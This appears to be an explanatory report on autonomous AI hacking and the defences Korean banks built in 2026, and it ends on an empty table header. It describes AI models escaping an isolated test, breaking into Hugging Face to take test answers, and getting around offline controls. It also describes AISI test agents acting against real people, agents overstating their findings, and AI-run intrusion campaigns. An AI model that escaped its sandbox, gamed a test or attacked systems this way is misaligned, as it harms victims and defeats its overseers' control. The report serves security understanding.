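# How Korean Banks Responded to the Threat of Autonomous AI Hacking in 2026

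## What is autonomous AI hacking, and what do Korean banks have to protect?

In July 2026, South Korea's largest banks were adopting AI security tools to defend against hacking by AI agents, programs in which an AI model plans steps, uses software tools, reads the results and continues with little human input. On 29 July, Lee (2026) reported in *Banks scramble to respond to autonomous AI hacking threats* that no major incident of this kind had yet hit the country's financial sector. Smalley (2026) reported in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that the first of a series of breaches at Korean financial firms came to light on 30 September, and that investigators later found traces of an AI hacking tool in several of them.

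Autonomous AI hacking is an attack in which an AI agent does most of the searching, planning and intrusion itself. A person may still pick the victim and approve the riskier moves, or may just type one instruction and leave. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what an intrusion involves.

### The stages of an intrusion

Network break-ins follow much the same order whoever carries them out. The attacker picks a target and probes it by listing the machines and services that can be reached from outside and noting what software each one runs. The attacker then looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. The flaw may be simple. For example, Langflow, an open-source program for building AI applications, lacked a login check in one place, so anyone who could reach it over the internet could make it run any code they chose.

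Using the flaw gives the attacker a foothold, often on a low-value machine. The attacker then collects passwords and access keys and tries them on neighbouring systems (security specialists call this lateral movement) to reach a database worth copying. Finally, the attacker has to get the data out.

Skilled people used to do all this by hand or with scanners they had to steer. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) explains that AI agents can now do much of the work of probing systems, finding flaws and working out how to exploit them. This lets attackers work faster and reach more systems. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) describes how an agent can scan one system, change its approach based on the results, and move on to the next target.

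*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives an unusually detailed account of how people and AI divided the work in a hacking operation. It describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets. Claude agents then mapped the networks, found flaws, and wrote and tested the code to exploit them. In one example, this took the agents one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Extracting a database took two to six hours of machine work and five to twenty minutes of a person's time. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People also had to approve the move from probing to attack,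 the use of stolen credentials and the choice of which data to take.

The agents also made false claims, so the operators had to check their results. Claude reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. In 2025 Anthropic still considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Attackers do not necessarily use AI agents for everything the agents can do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of the actors behind them, 69 per cent had used Claude to develop tools for an attack, mostly malware. Only 54, or 6.5 per cent, had used it for lateral movement. The sample covers only one company's models and only accounts with enough detail to classify. In the second half of that period, tool-building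 became less common, while the discovery of user accounts and the automated removal of data, which both imply access to the victim's network, became more common.

By September 2026, AI had taken on a larger role in the most advanced attacks. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable, so they do not show how often criminals in general use AI this way.

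### Three degrees of autonomy

In the least autonomous arrangement, AI advises a person who does the hacking. PentestGPT, for example, can suggest a line of attack and write code for it, but a person has to carry out the plan, so the attack can go no faster than that person works. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) puts such tools at Level 2 on its six-level scale for security tools, which is modelled on the one for self-driving cars.

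A person directing agents works more like a manager who approves work. In the clearest example, the 2025 espionage campaign, the operators could pursue several victims in parallel because each intrusion needed only minutes of their attention.

An agent working alone gets no human direction on individual steps once the attack begins. The security firm Sysdig published such a case in early July 2026 and named the attacker JADEPUFFER. It was a ransomware attack, which locks or destroys data and demands payment. The agent got in through the missing login check in Langflow, according to Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers Identify First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack* (2026). The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) reports that the agent then stole credentials, wiped a production database and left a ransom note that the victim could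 never satisfy.

The same month, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a breach carried out by AI models under evaluation, with no criminal behind it. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, reports that the models took thousands of actions. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had noted that nobody had reported a real-world, end-to-end attack by a general-purpose AI system, but that was out of date five months later.

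There is no sharp line between directing an agent and leaving it alone. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* retells a case that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published on 30 July. The operator sent one instruction over the messaging app Telegram. The agent tried Langflow first, but found only 84 live installations, probably none of which it could exploit, and dropped them. Without being told to, it then compared ten families of software by number of installations and severity of known flaws, and chose a new target.

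A person started that agent, and a person may well have started JADEPUFFER too, since Sysdig describes only what happened after the attack began. Saying that an agent worked "alone" is best read as describing how the attack proceeded, regardless of who launched it. This is a much lower standard than Level 5 in *Cybersecurity AI*, where AI would handle every security task in all conditions, and none of these cases comes close to Level 5.

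The distinction matters to defenders mostly because it affects how much time they have to respond. Security teams have automated the detection of suspicious activity and many of the scripted responses to it, but human analysts still judge which alerts are real and choose the remedy. *BlueSTAR* argues that this division of work was sound while attacks moved at human speed. Analysts regain some time if a person must approve each stage of an attack, because the agent has to wait for approval when it could otherwise continue through the night.

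### Penetration tests

Companies also commission penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on their own systems to find vulnerabilities before criminals do. A test follows the stages of a real intrusion but stops short of theft. Traditionally, human experts ran these tests with tools like Nessus, which scans for known flaws, and Metasploit, which delivers the code that exploits them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes these tools as passive instruments, which give mostly predictable results and leave the thinking to the operator. An AI agent takes over part of that thinking. It can change tactics and carry out several steps in sequence, at lower cost than a team of specialists.

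That makes it attractive to banks and thieves for the same reasons. The espionage group of 2025 relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration-testing tools, and its members got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of legitimate security firms testing defences. In Korea, Woori Financial Group launched Xint, an AI penetration-testing product from the Korean firm Theori, in May 2026. In the autumn, investigators found traces of ARTEX, another AI penetration-testing tool, which is open-source and in Chinese. Whether using either tool is a test or a crime depends on the system owner's permission.

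### What the banks hold

Korea's five largest lenders are KB Kookmin, Shinhan, Hana, Woori and NH NongHyup. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 they held 675.5 trillion won, about $500 billion, in demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time. It puts their fixed-term deposits at slightly more than 1,000 trillion won. Woori's chief executive told a parliamentary audit in October that the bank faces around 200 attempted break-ins a day, according to *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026).

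Customers reach these banks mainly through a phone or a browser. Internet banking, which in the Bank of Korea's statistics includes mobile apps, made up 83.2 per cent of all banking transactions in early 2024, up from 16.5 per cent in early 2005, according to Daum's *More than 80% of banking transactions in Korea now online*. In the first half of 2025 domestic banks handled 27.35 million such transactions a day, 10.4 per cent more than a year earlier, The Asia Business Daily reported. Registrations reached 207 million in 2022, in a country of about 52 million people, because the total in The Asia Business Daily's *Mobile Banking Rapid Growth Continues* counts a person once for each bank where they registered. The banks therefore hold a great deal of personal data and run many systems that have to respond to outside requests.

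Those systems are not equally protected. A bank's core network holds the accounts and moves the money. Its supporting network consists of the less protected systems around the core, such as those that serve employees, outside contractors and loan agents.

A customer might apply for a loan through an agent, a salesperson outside the bank who brings it borrowers. The agent enters the applicant's details on a lookup page and sees an income and a loan limit. That page belongs to the supporting network. The core network handles granting the loan and depositing the money in the customer's account. An intruder who gets into the lookup page can copy many applicants' incomes and telephone numbers but cannot transfer money from there.

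The autumn attackers took roughly this route. *Gov't issues consumer alert, launches monthlong effort to prevent fraud* (Jun, 2026) reported signs that they had exploited weaknesses in business support systems and in lookup services for employees and loan agents. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor of information security at Dongguk University, told Lee that the attackers had come in through a window instead of the front door.

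Customer data outside the core also needs serious protection. A telephone number alone is of little use to a criminal, but Hwang Sung-ho, who manages the Korean business of the software company Nord Security, told Park that a number combined with its owner's income and loan limit is enough for a convincing call from a fake loan adviser. The customer may then hand over the money that the intruder could not reach.

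Three public bodies oversee how the banks protect all this. The Financial Services Commission (FSC), a government agency with legal authority over financial policy and supervision, makes the rules. One of its bureaus handles policy on financial information security. Devex's *Financial Services Commission (South Korea)* explains that the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), which dates from 1999, inspects firms under the FSC's guidance. In October, for instance, FSS analysts identified about 30 internet addresses associated with the attacks, and the FSS told firms to check that they had blocked them. The Financial Security Institute (FSI), the sector's security body, supplies technical expertise.

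On 10 June 2026 the chairman of the Financial Services Commission (FSC) met the heads of the five big financial holding companies, the banks' parent groups, to discuss the threat from frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time. He told them to make sure all their subsidiaries had adequate defences against it, according to the FSC's *FSC Chairman meets with financial holding companies to discuss cyber defense capacity* (2026). He also pointed to the easing of network separation, a rule that had restricted the banks' own use of AI by requiring financial firms to keep their internal networks apart from the internet.

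## Why did banks and regulators take the threat seriously by July 2026?

In April, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview alarmed financial regulators in Washington, London and Seoul. The FSC chairman met with the banking groups two months later, in June. OpenAI added to the concern on 21 July when it disclosed that its own models had broken into another company's systems. Lee cited the OpenAI case and an earlier Anthropic demonstration, evidently of Mythos, to explain why Korean banks were adopting AI security tools.

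### Mythos and its reception in Korea

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and decided against a general release. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance.

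One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in many firewalls, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Developers had patched all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

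Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of organisations so they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and none was Korean. Anthropic also warned that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely.

Regulators reacted within days. The US Treasury Secretary and the Federal Reserve called the heads of large American banks, and British authorities began an emergency risk assessment, according to Financial News' *Ultra-Powerful AI 'Mythos' Triggers Global Cybersecurity and Financial Alarm* (2026). On 13 April the FSS summoned security staff from the major Korean banks. Two days later the FSC's vice chairman, Kwon Dae-young, led an emergency meeting with the FSS, the FSI and the security chiefs of banks and insurers, as Jun (2026) reported in *Korean financial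 firms brace for AI-driven cyber risks from Mythos*.

Banks had particular reasons to worry. Their payment and transfer systems connect to one another in real time, so trouble at one institution can spread, and customers who lose confidence can start a bank run. Many also run decades-old systems beside new ones, which can leave gaps in security. An industry official told Jun that Korea could not consider itself immune because it relied heavily on foreign software. Mythos had found flaws in operating systems and browsers used worldwide, so Korean banks were exposed even if no attacker targeted them specifically.

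Financial News reported that the FSC's and FSS's existing AI guidelines dealt mainly with data use, consumer protection and algorithmic transparency. Korea had no concrete plan that treated an AI-driven attack as a danger to the whole financial system. One security expert called for stress tests and practice scenarios built around AI attacks on financial firms.

The FSC set up a task force that month with the FSS, the FSI and security chiefs from across the industry. By May, the FSC saw Mythos as both a danger and a tool. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reported the FSC's view that such models could find old flaws that existing scanners miss, and might eventually be able to plan and carry out attacks on their own. Banks could use the same abilities to find their own weaknesses first. At a press conference on 21 May, covered in The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Eokwon*, the FSC's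 chairman, Lee Eog-weon, called a new security framework urgent and named Mythos as the reason. Kwon told security chiefs the next day that no financial firm could be entirely immune to these threats, so firms would have to keep up basic security practices. The FSC's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector to Boost Innovation* (2026) records that meeting and the decision to relax network separation for AI used in security.

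The authorities were also working to a deadline. Anthropic had promised to report publicly within 90 days, by early July, on what it had learned and which vulnerabilities it could disclose. On 7 May, The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Firms to Use Security AI on Internal Networks Amid 'Mythos Shock'* reported that Korea wanted its defences in place before a Mythos disclosure in July, probably Anthropic's report. Publishing a flaw helps firms that patch quickly, but it also helps attackers find it in systems that haven't been patched. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June.

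On 10 July the FSC chairman told financial executives that the authorities would move quickly to "defend AI attacks with AI", according to Financial News' *Lee Eok-won* (2026). The Korean authorities had therefore settled their policy before they heard about the OpenAI incident. Some banks had also acted by then. Shinhan had been running penetration tests with generative AI since June, and Woori had launched Xint in May, so soon after Mythos that it had probably begun planning earlier.

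### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

When Hugging Face disclosed its breach in July, it did not know whose AI had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the attack.

OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws. To measure the most they could do, it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. The test environment was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the models escaped. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its live systems and took the answers from a database. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. In its technical report the following month, it confirmed that they had got around the controls meant to keep them offline.

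The intruders gained administrator rights on some of Hugging Face's internal machines and could have rewritten the company's private code. Staff found no sign that the intruders had altered the company's public models and datasets. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the staff ran an AI model on their own hardware to reconstruct the attack as a timeline of about 17,600 logged events.

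A writer for Fortune (2026) called the Hugging Face breach "the first significant autonomous AI hack". The JADEPUFFER ransomware case had become public earlier that month, so whether the breach was the first depends on what counts as significant. The cases also differ in intent, which matters to a bank. Whoever launched JADEPUFFER presumably wanted money, but nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's models chose the target themselves and got into a real company's systems without seeing its source code.

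The attack does not mean that Korean criminals could have done the same in July. It used some of the strongest models in existence, with their safeguards off and a large amount of computing power, and OpenAI had never intended to release the prototype. OpenAI's security team also spotted the unusual activity, and Hugging Face's staff and their own AI agents detected and stopped it, but only after the intruders had gained a good deal of control.

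### What independent tests measured

Anthropic and OpenAI were describing their own products, so outside measurements are stronger evidence. The fullest series of these measurements comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models.

One of AISI's tests uses puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

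Because a real intrusion requires many skills in sequence and each puzzle tests only one, AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four separate sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test does not measure whether it could break in from outside. AISI has since added two other networks, Cooling Tower and the much harder Zero Energy.

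| Simulated network | Model | AISI's report (2026) | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
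| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | December | Every completed run |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model succeeds three times in ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent, so luck could explain the difference between three successes and six. The average number of steps completed is more informative. Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the April test, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

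Even a 30 per cent success rate would be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, five of them give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. But in a real network, each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks the best models complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Mythos solved all six of the longest tasks, each of which takes an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt, so the test could not show the model's limit. AISI cautions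 that it has few human timings for those six tasks and cannot tell whether the faster pace will last.

GPT-5.5's results showed that Anthropic was not the only developer whose models had advanced hacking abilities. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported AISI's conclusion that these abilities came from general progress in reasoning, coding and autonomy. If so, other developers would reach the same level without trying to build a hacking model, and Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos could only delay the threat. The Decoder also reported that by July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on The Last Ones.

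How much time it bought depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot monitor or ban users, and users can remove the safeguards. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, AISI found that the best open-weight models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier through most of 2025. If the four-to-seven-month gap applied to Mythos, criminals could have had a free equivalent between August and November 2026. AISI did not predict this, because it could not tell whether open-weight developers would match Mythos's sudden jump.

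A full-length attempt on The Last Ones was inexpensive, at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI tested. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025.

Korean specialists had similar concerns. On 24 July, Lee Sang-geun, a professor of information security at Korea University, told a conference that by about 2028 anyone able to pay for the AI might be able to attempt a hack with a one-line command. He also said that attackers used to take an average of 2.3 years to exploit a flaw after its disclosure, but now exploit it about eight hours before disclosure, as Kim (2026) reported for ZDNet Korea.

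### The case against alarm

Many of those raising the alarm stood to gain from it. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company that sells AI defences and was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, told financial firms in May that they had to "meet AI with AI". Its release reported a 43 per cent rise over two years in "hands-on-keyboard" intrusions at financial institutions, but a person operates the attack in such intrusions, so the figure is weak evidence about autonomous AI. Anthropic had a model to sell. Korean financial firms had long wanted looser network separation so that they could use generative AI in their ordinary work, and a frightening model gave them a better argument for it.

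Epoch AI, a research group, examined whether Anthropic had exaggerated. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better than older models at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities in May were 262 per cent above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also offered its partners and other participants up to $100 million worth of use of the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on them. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found just one minor vulnerability and raised four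 false alarms. The charge that Anthropic exaggerated therefore has some merit for its claims about finding flaws, but much less for its claims about attack. This distinction offers banks limited comfort, since an attacker can use a flaw that somebody else has found.

A more serious objection was that AISI's simulation, The Last Ones, had no security staff watching the network and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded in April that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but that nobody could say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A large bank should be harder to break into, although its supporting network may be more like the simulation than its core is.

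Other tests found similar limits. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, reported in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model completed seven of 11 long attack scenarios but only 19 of 197 challenges in its FrontierCyber suite. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests published in June, found that frontier systems could exploit real flaws in web applications and move through company-like networks, though they completed only some of the tasks. In August, *RangeFactory* (2026) tested agents on more than 1,100 simulated networks where they had to use each break-in to reach the next target. The agents were much better at the first break-in than at moving between sections of the network. This result is encouraging for banks that keep their core systems well separated, but it offers little reassurance to customers whose data is stored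 outside those systems.

The Hugging Face breach had already weakened this objection by July, because it involved live systems and a working security team. Another case came to light on 28 July, when AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and discovered that AI agents in a routine test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI explained in its *Incident Report* that it had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters.

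The models then improved further. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in its safety rules. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, and building working attacks on them, without human help. Irregular's tests in September pointed to a lower level. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model posed a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra solved all of Irregular's separate tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On tasks that required it to avoid detection, it scored only 52 per cent, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51. Those results suggest that good monitoring was still very valuable.

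On 1 December AISI published the strongest evidence so far that AI can beat more than just weak networks. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers had not planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models found their own way through in every completed run. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the public would not get the same results from them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that progress in frontier AI had changed the risks for every organisation. Stronger controls do not make a network fully hardened, so AISI's result does not contradict Irregular's. Louis Low, a communications executive at the Chinese technology company Huawei,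 had told the July conference in Korea that no AI model, however powerful, could get into a sufficiently robust system. That may still be true, but a system now had to be much more robust to keep AI out than it had eight months earlier.

The remaining objection was that, as of 29 July, nobody had reported a major autonomous AI attack on a Korean financial firm. But this was to be expected even if the danger was real and growing, because Mythos was less than four months old, Anthropic had restricted access to it, and AISI had found that freely available models were still months behind. The first of the autumn breaches came to light two months later.

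## What had each bank put in place by July 2026?

When Lee's article appeared on 29 July 2026, Woori and Shinhan were using AI to attack their own systems and look for vulnerabilities. Hana was introducing a broader set of AI defences in stages, and KB Kookmin was building a system to inspect its security. Lee did not mention NH NongHyup, the fifth big bank.

Most of this work began before July, and some was still unfinished well after. Jun reported in April that Korean financial firms were improving their AI-based threat detection, checking their systems for vulnerabilities and upgrading their real-time monitoring.

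Nearly all the detail about individual banks comes from the banks or their suppliers. The main outside check is the FSS's count of the penetration tests that banks ran up to August 2026, which suggests that AI agents played a much smaller part in their testing than the announcements imply.

### Woori

Woori Financial Group, the bank's parent, launched Xint in May, according to Lee. Xint's supplier, Theori, specialises in authorised hacking and has advised Google, Microsoft and Samsung Electronics on security. Woori bought the Xint Web version, which starts from a web address and looks for flaws from the outside. The group told Lee that a security assessment now took less than 12 hours, down from about two weeks, and that Xint had found vulnerabilities that earlier tests had missed. Lee did not report how many there were or how serious they were.

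The sources differ on whether Woori's continuous testing had begun by early August. 방 (2026), in *티오리, 우리금융그룹에 AI 모의해킹 '진트 웹' 공급*, reported that Theori announced on 3 August that it had supplied Xint Web to Woori and that continuous checks had begun. According to the supplier's English announcement two days later (Xint, 2026), Woori was receiving the product "in order to launch" continuous inspection. Woori may have used Xint for single assessments from May and moved to round-the-clock testing around the beginning of August. In that case, the tool was in use when Lee wrote, but continuous testing was either very new or had not yet started.

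Xint Web covers the group's main web applications. Woori's statement in the August announcement was partly a promise, since the group said it *would* set up continuous checks for these applications. Woori did not list the applications, so it is unclear whether they included minor pages such as the ones loan agents use. The tool finds flaws for staff to fix, and Woori did not claim that it could detect or respond to intruders.

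Because Xint Web works from outside, Woori could probably start using it without waiting for the exemptions from network separation that regulators granted in June.

Theori called Woori the first Korean financial group to adopt an AI penetration-testing product. KB Financial Group had said in May that it was already running simulated attacks with an AI agent, so Theori's claim is true only if "product" means a finished product from an outside supplier.

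### Shinhan

Shinhan Bank had been running penetration tests with generative AI since June. Lee reported that the bank was also using the technology to improve how it detects and responds to threats "across its systems". This purpose is wider than Woori's, but Lee described it much more vaguely, without naming the supplier, the AI model, or the systems tested by the end of July.

Also in June, Shinhan received its exemption from network separation, which allowed it to use outside AI services for security. The bank may therefore have been using a commercial model over the internet. In May, The Asia Business Daily reported that financial firms were likely to begin with established models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus, and turn to something like Mythos later. That was a forecast for the whole industry, so it does not show which model Shinhan chose.

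Shinhan's parent group had already said in late May that it was bringing its own AI diagnostic tools into vulnerability checks and simulated attacks, according to Digital Today. It is unclear whether the bank's June programme used these tools, replaced them or ran alongside them.

The group also said it was tracking the systems that outsiders can reach, using automated monitoring to analyse new threats, and searching the dark web, where criminals trade stolen data. Shinhan Bank had also taken part in a government pilot of "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every user and device again at each request, even those already inside. This can slow an intruder who has taken over one machine and wants to reach the next, and it does not depend on AI. The group planned to extend a security model based on the pilot to its other companies.

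### Hana

Hana Financial Group had the most ambitious plan but disclosed little about it. It told Lee that it was building the Hana AI Security Framework (HASF) in-house to use AI in every stage of its security work, which presumably includes finding flaws, detecting intrusions and helping staff respond to them. It also said that it had begun introducing the framework in phases, so some of it may have been working by July. Lee did not report which parts, if any, were working, which of the group's companies had them, or whether HASF relied on an outside developer's model.

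In May, Hana told Digital Today that it was already checking its internet-facing systems for vulnerabilities in real time and operating a zero-trust system. It presented both as part of its work on AI-based security, but ordinary scanners can also check exposed systems continuously, so AI may not have been doing the checking. The group was still expanding its simulated attacks and its use of AI security products.

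Lee also described Hana as the first financial institution selected for the government's tests of generative AI in cybersecurity. The list of participants does not support this. The Financial Services Commission had planned from the start to admit about ten firms in the first round. On 23 June 김 (2026), in *보안목적 AI '망분리 의무' 적용 안한다…금융사 10곳에 비조치의견서 발급*, named the ten:

- Banks: Shinhan, Hana, Woori and KakaoBank
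- Securities firms: KB Securities, NH Investment & Securities and Mirae Asset Securities
- Insurers: Samsung Fire & Marine and Hanwha Life
- Card company: Hyundai Card

Hana was therefore one of the first ten, along with two of its closest rivals. It may have applied or heard back first, but 김 did not report the order. Selection gave a firm permission to try AI tools for a year, but did not mean it had a working tool.

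### KB Kookmin

KB Kookmin told Lee in July that it was building an AI-based security inspection system to protect customer data better. On 24 August, *은행 보안도 AI 전환…'실제 공격 가능성'까지 검증* (류, 2026) reported that the bank was still working towards such a system. It would look for flaws in financial software by analysing the finished program, without needing the source code its programmers wrote. It would then work out how an attack might proceed and what damage it could do, and produce code that reproduces the attack.

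Working without source code matters because banks run a lot of software from outside suppliers, who may not share their code. Scanners tend to produce long lists of possible flaws, and reproducing the attack shows staff which of them an intruder could use.

In late May, two months before Lee's article, KB Kookmin's parent, KB Financial Group, had made much stronger claims. It told Digital Today that it already ran simulated hacking to look for flaws, using its own AI agent and AI from outside specialists. To catch intrusions, it also had a 24-hour monitoring system that combined an AI agent with robotic process automation (software that carries out routine steps by fixed rules). Woori did not claim that Xint could catch intrusions. KB Financial had also opened a Group Cyber Security Center, which it called the financial sector's first pre-emptive system based on simulated intrusions, and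 had completed a three-stage zero-trust project for its cloud systems.

These accounts are compatible if the group was running its own simulated attacks while the bank built a separate system for examining software. But Lee's article alone would make KB seem further behind than it said it was, and the May claims alone might suggest that the bank already had everything the group described. KB did not say how much of the bank its simulated attacks and monitoring covered.

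KB Kookmin was also not among the ten firms approved in June, although KB Securities was. The next round came in September, with the Financial Services Commission's *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026), so in July KB Kookmin did not have the exemption that Shinhan, Hana and Woori had. It could still have used AI tools that ran on its own computers or tested its websites from outside.

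### How often banks tested with AI agents

The FSS's figures cover all 20 Korean banks and come from the office of Park Sang-hyuk, a member of the National Assembly. 박 and 서 (2026) published them on 5 October in *AI 해킹은 날뛰는데"..은행 모의해킹, 90%가 '구식'..사실상 속수무책*. No bank had used an AI agent in a penetration test before 2026. In the first eight months of that year, nine of 78 tests used one.

| Type of bank | Banks | Penetration tests | Tests using AI agents |
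|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, including KB Kookmin, Shinhan, Hana and Woori | 7 | 44 | 4 (9.1%) |
| Regional | 5 | 13 | 1 (7.7%) |
| Internet-only | 3 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| Special, including NH NongHyup | 5 | 13 | 0 |
| All | 20 | 78 | 9 (11.5%) |

Since the count runs to August, the total at the end of July cannot have been higher than nine.

Four tests at seven commercial banks is low, given that Woori spoke of continuous testing and Shinhan had been using generative AI since June. Part of the gap may come from how the FSS counts tests. The FSS could treat months of continuous checks as a single test, or leave out tests that a parent group ran. Some of Shinhan's tests might not count either, because a human tester who asks an AI model for advice is not using an agent. The published figures are not broken down by bank, so they cannot be used to check any one bank's claim. They show that most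 formal testing at the large banks still did not use AI agents.

The headline of the report by 박 and 서 calls the other 90 per cent or so of the tests outdated, which goes too far, because a skilled human team can find flaws that an agent misses. The figures don't cover what either kind of test found. They show only that banks had barely begun to adopt the new method, which accounted for roughly 10 per cent of tests.

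### NH NongHyup and the smaller banks

The figures are most informative about NH NongHyup. It is one of five special banks, most of which serve a public or cooperative purpose, and none of the five had used an AI agent in a penetration test by August. NH NongHyup may still have been using AI for other purposes, such as monitoring. It was not among the ten firms approved in June, though its sister company NH Investment & Securities was.

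NH NongHyup lacked AI-led tests even though it had been warned of the threat. The head of its parent group attended the FSC chairman's meeting on 10 June, according to *FSC chief urges top financial groups to brace for AI-era hacking* (Kim, 2026). On 19 October, after the attacks, the bank's chief executive, Kang Tae-young, and the heads of the other four banks promised parliament stronger AI defences, according to *5대 은행장, 잇단 해킹에 보안 강화 약속…AI 대응 확대* (류, 2026).

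The internet-only banks, KakaoBank, K bank and Toss Bank, used AI agents in half of their tests, the highest share of any group. That share slightly overstates their progress because they ran few tests overall, fewer than three per bank compared with about six at the commercial banks. Even so, the three internet-only banks ran as many AI-led tests as seven commercial banks. The FSS figures do not show which of the three ran them or with what tools. Of the three, only KakaoBank had a June exemption.

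The five regional banks ran one AI-led test between them. A person in the financial security industry told 박 and 서 that the large banks were at least acquiring the staff and systems to prepare for AI-based attacks, but that the regional banks could become the weak link.

### Insurers and card companies

Much less is known about the insurers and card companies, which the FSS count leaves out. Samsung Fire & Marine, Hanwha Life and Hyundai Card had permission to test AI security tools from June. According to Financial News, the FSC's chairman said on 10 July that the tests had been in effect since June, so these companies may well have been trying out tools by the time of Lee's article. The chairman didn't say which tools they chose or which systems they tested, and the list of approved firms doesn't include this either. Samsung Fire & Marine received an FSC award for information security at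 the event where the chairman spoke, but the award was for contributing to the industry's stability and doesn't show that the company had AI defences in place.

### The position in July

The table lists the parent groups' claims separately from their banks' claims because a group's tool may not cover all of its bank's systems.

| Bank or group | Tool | Status in July 2026 | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
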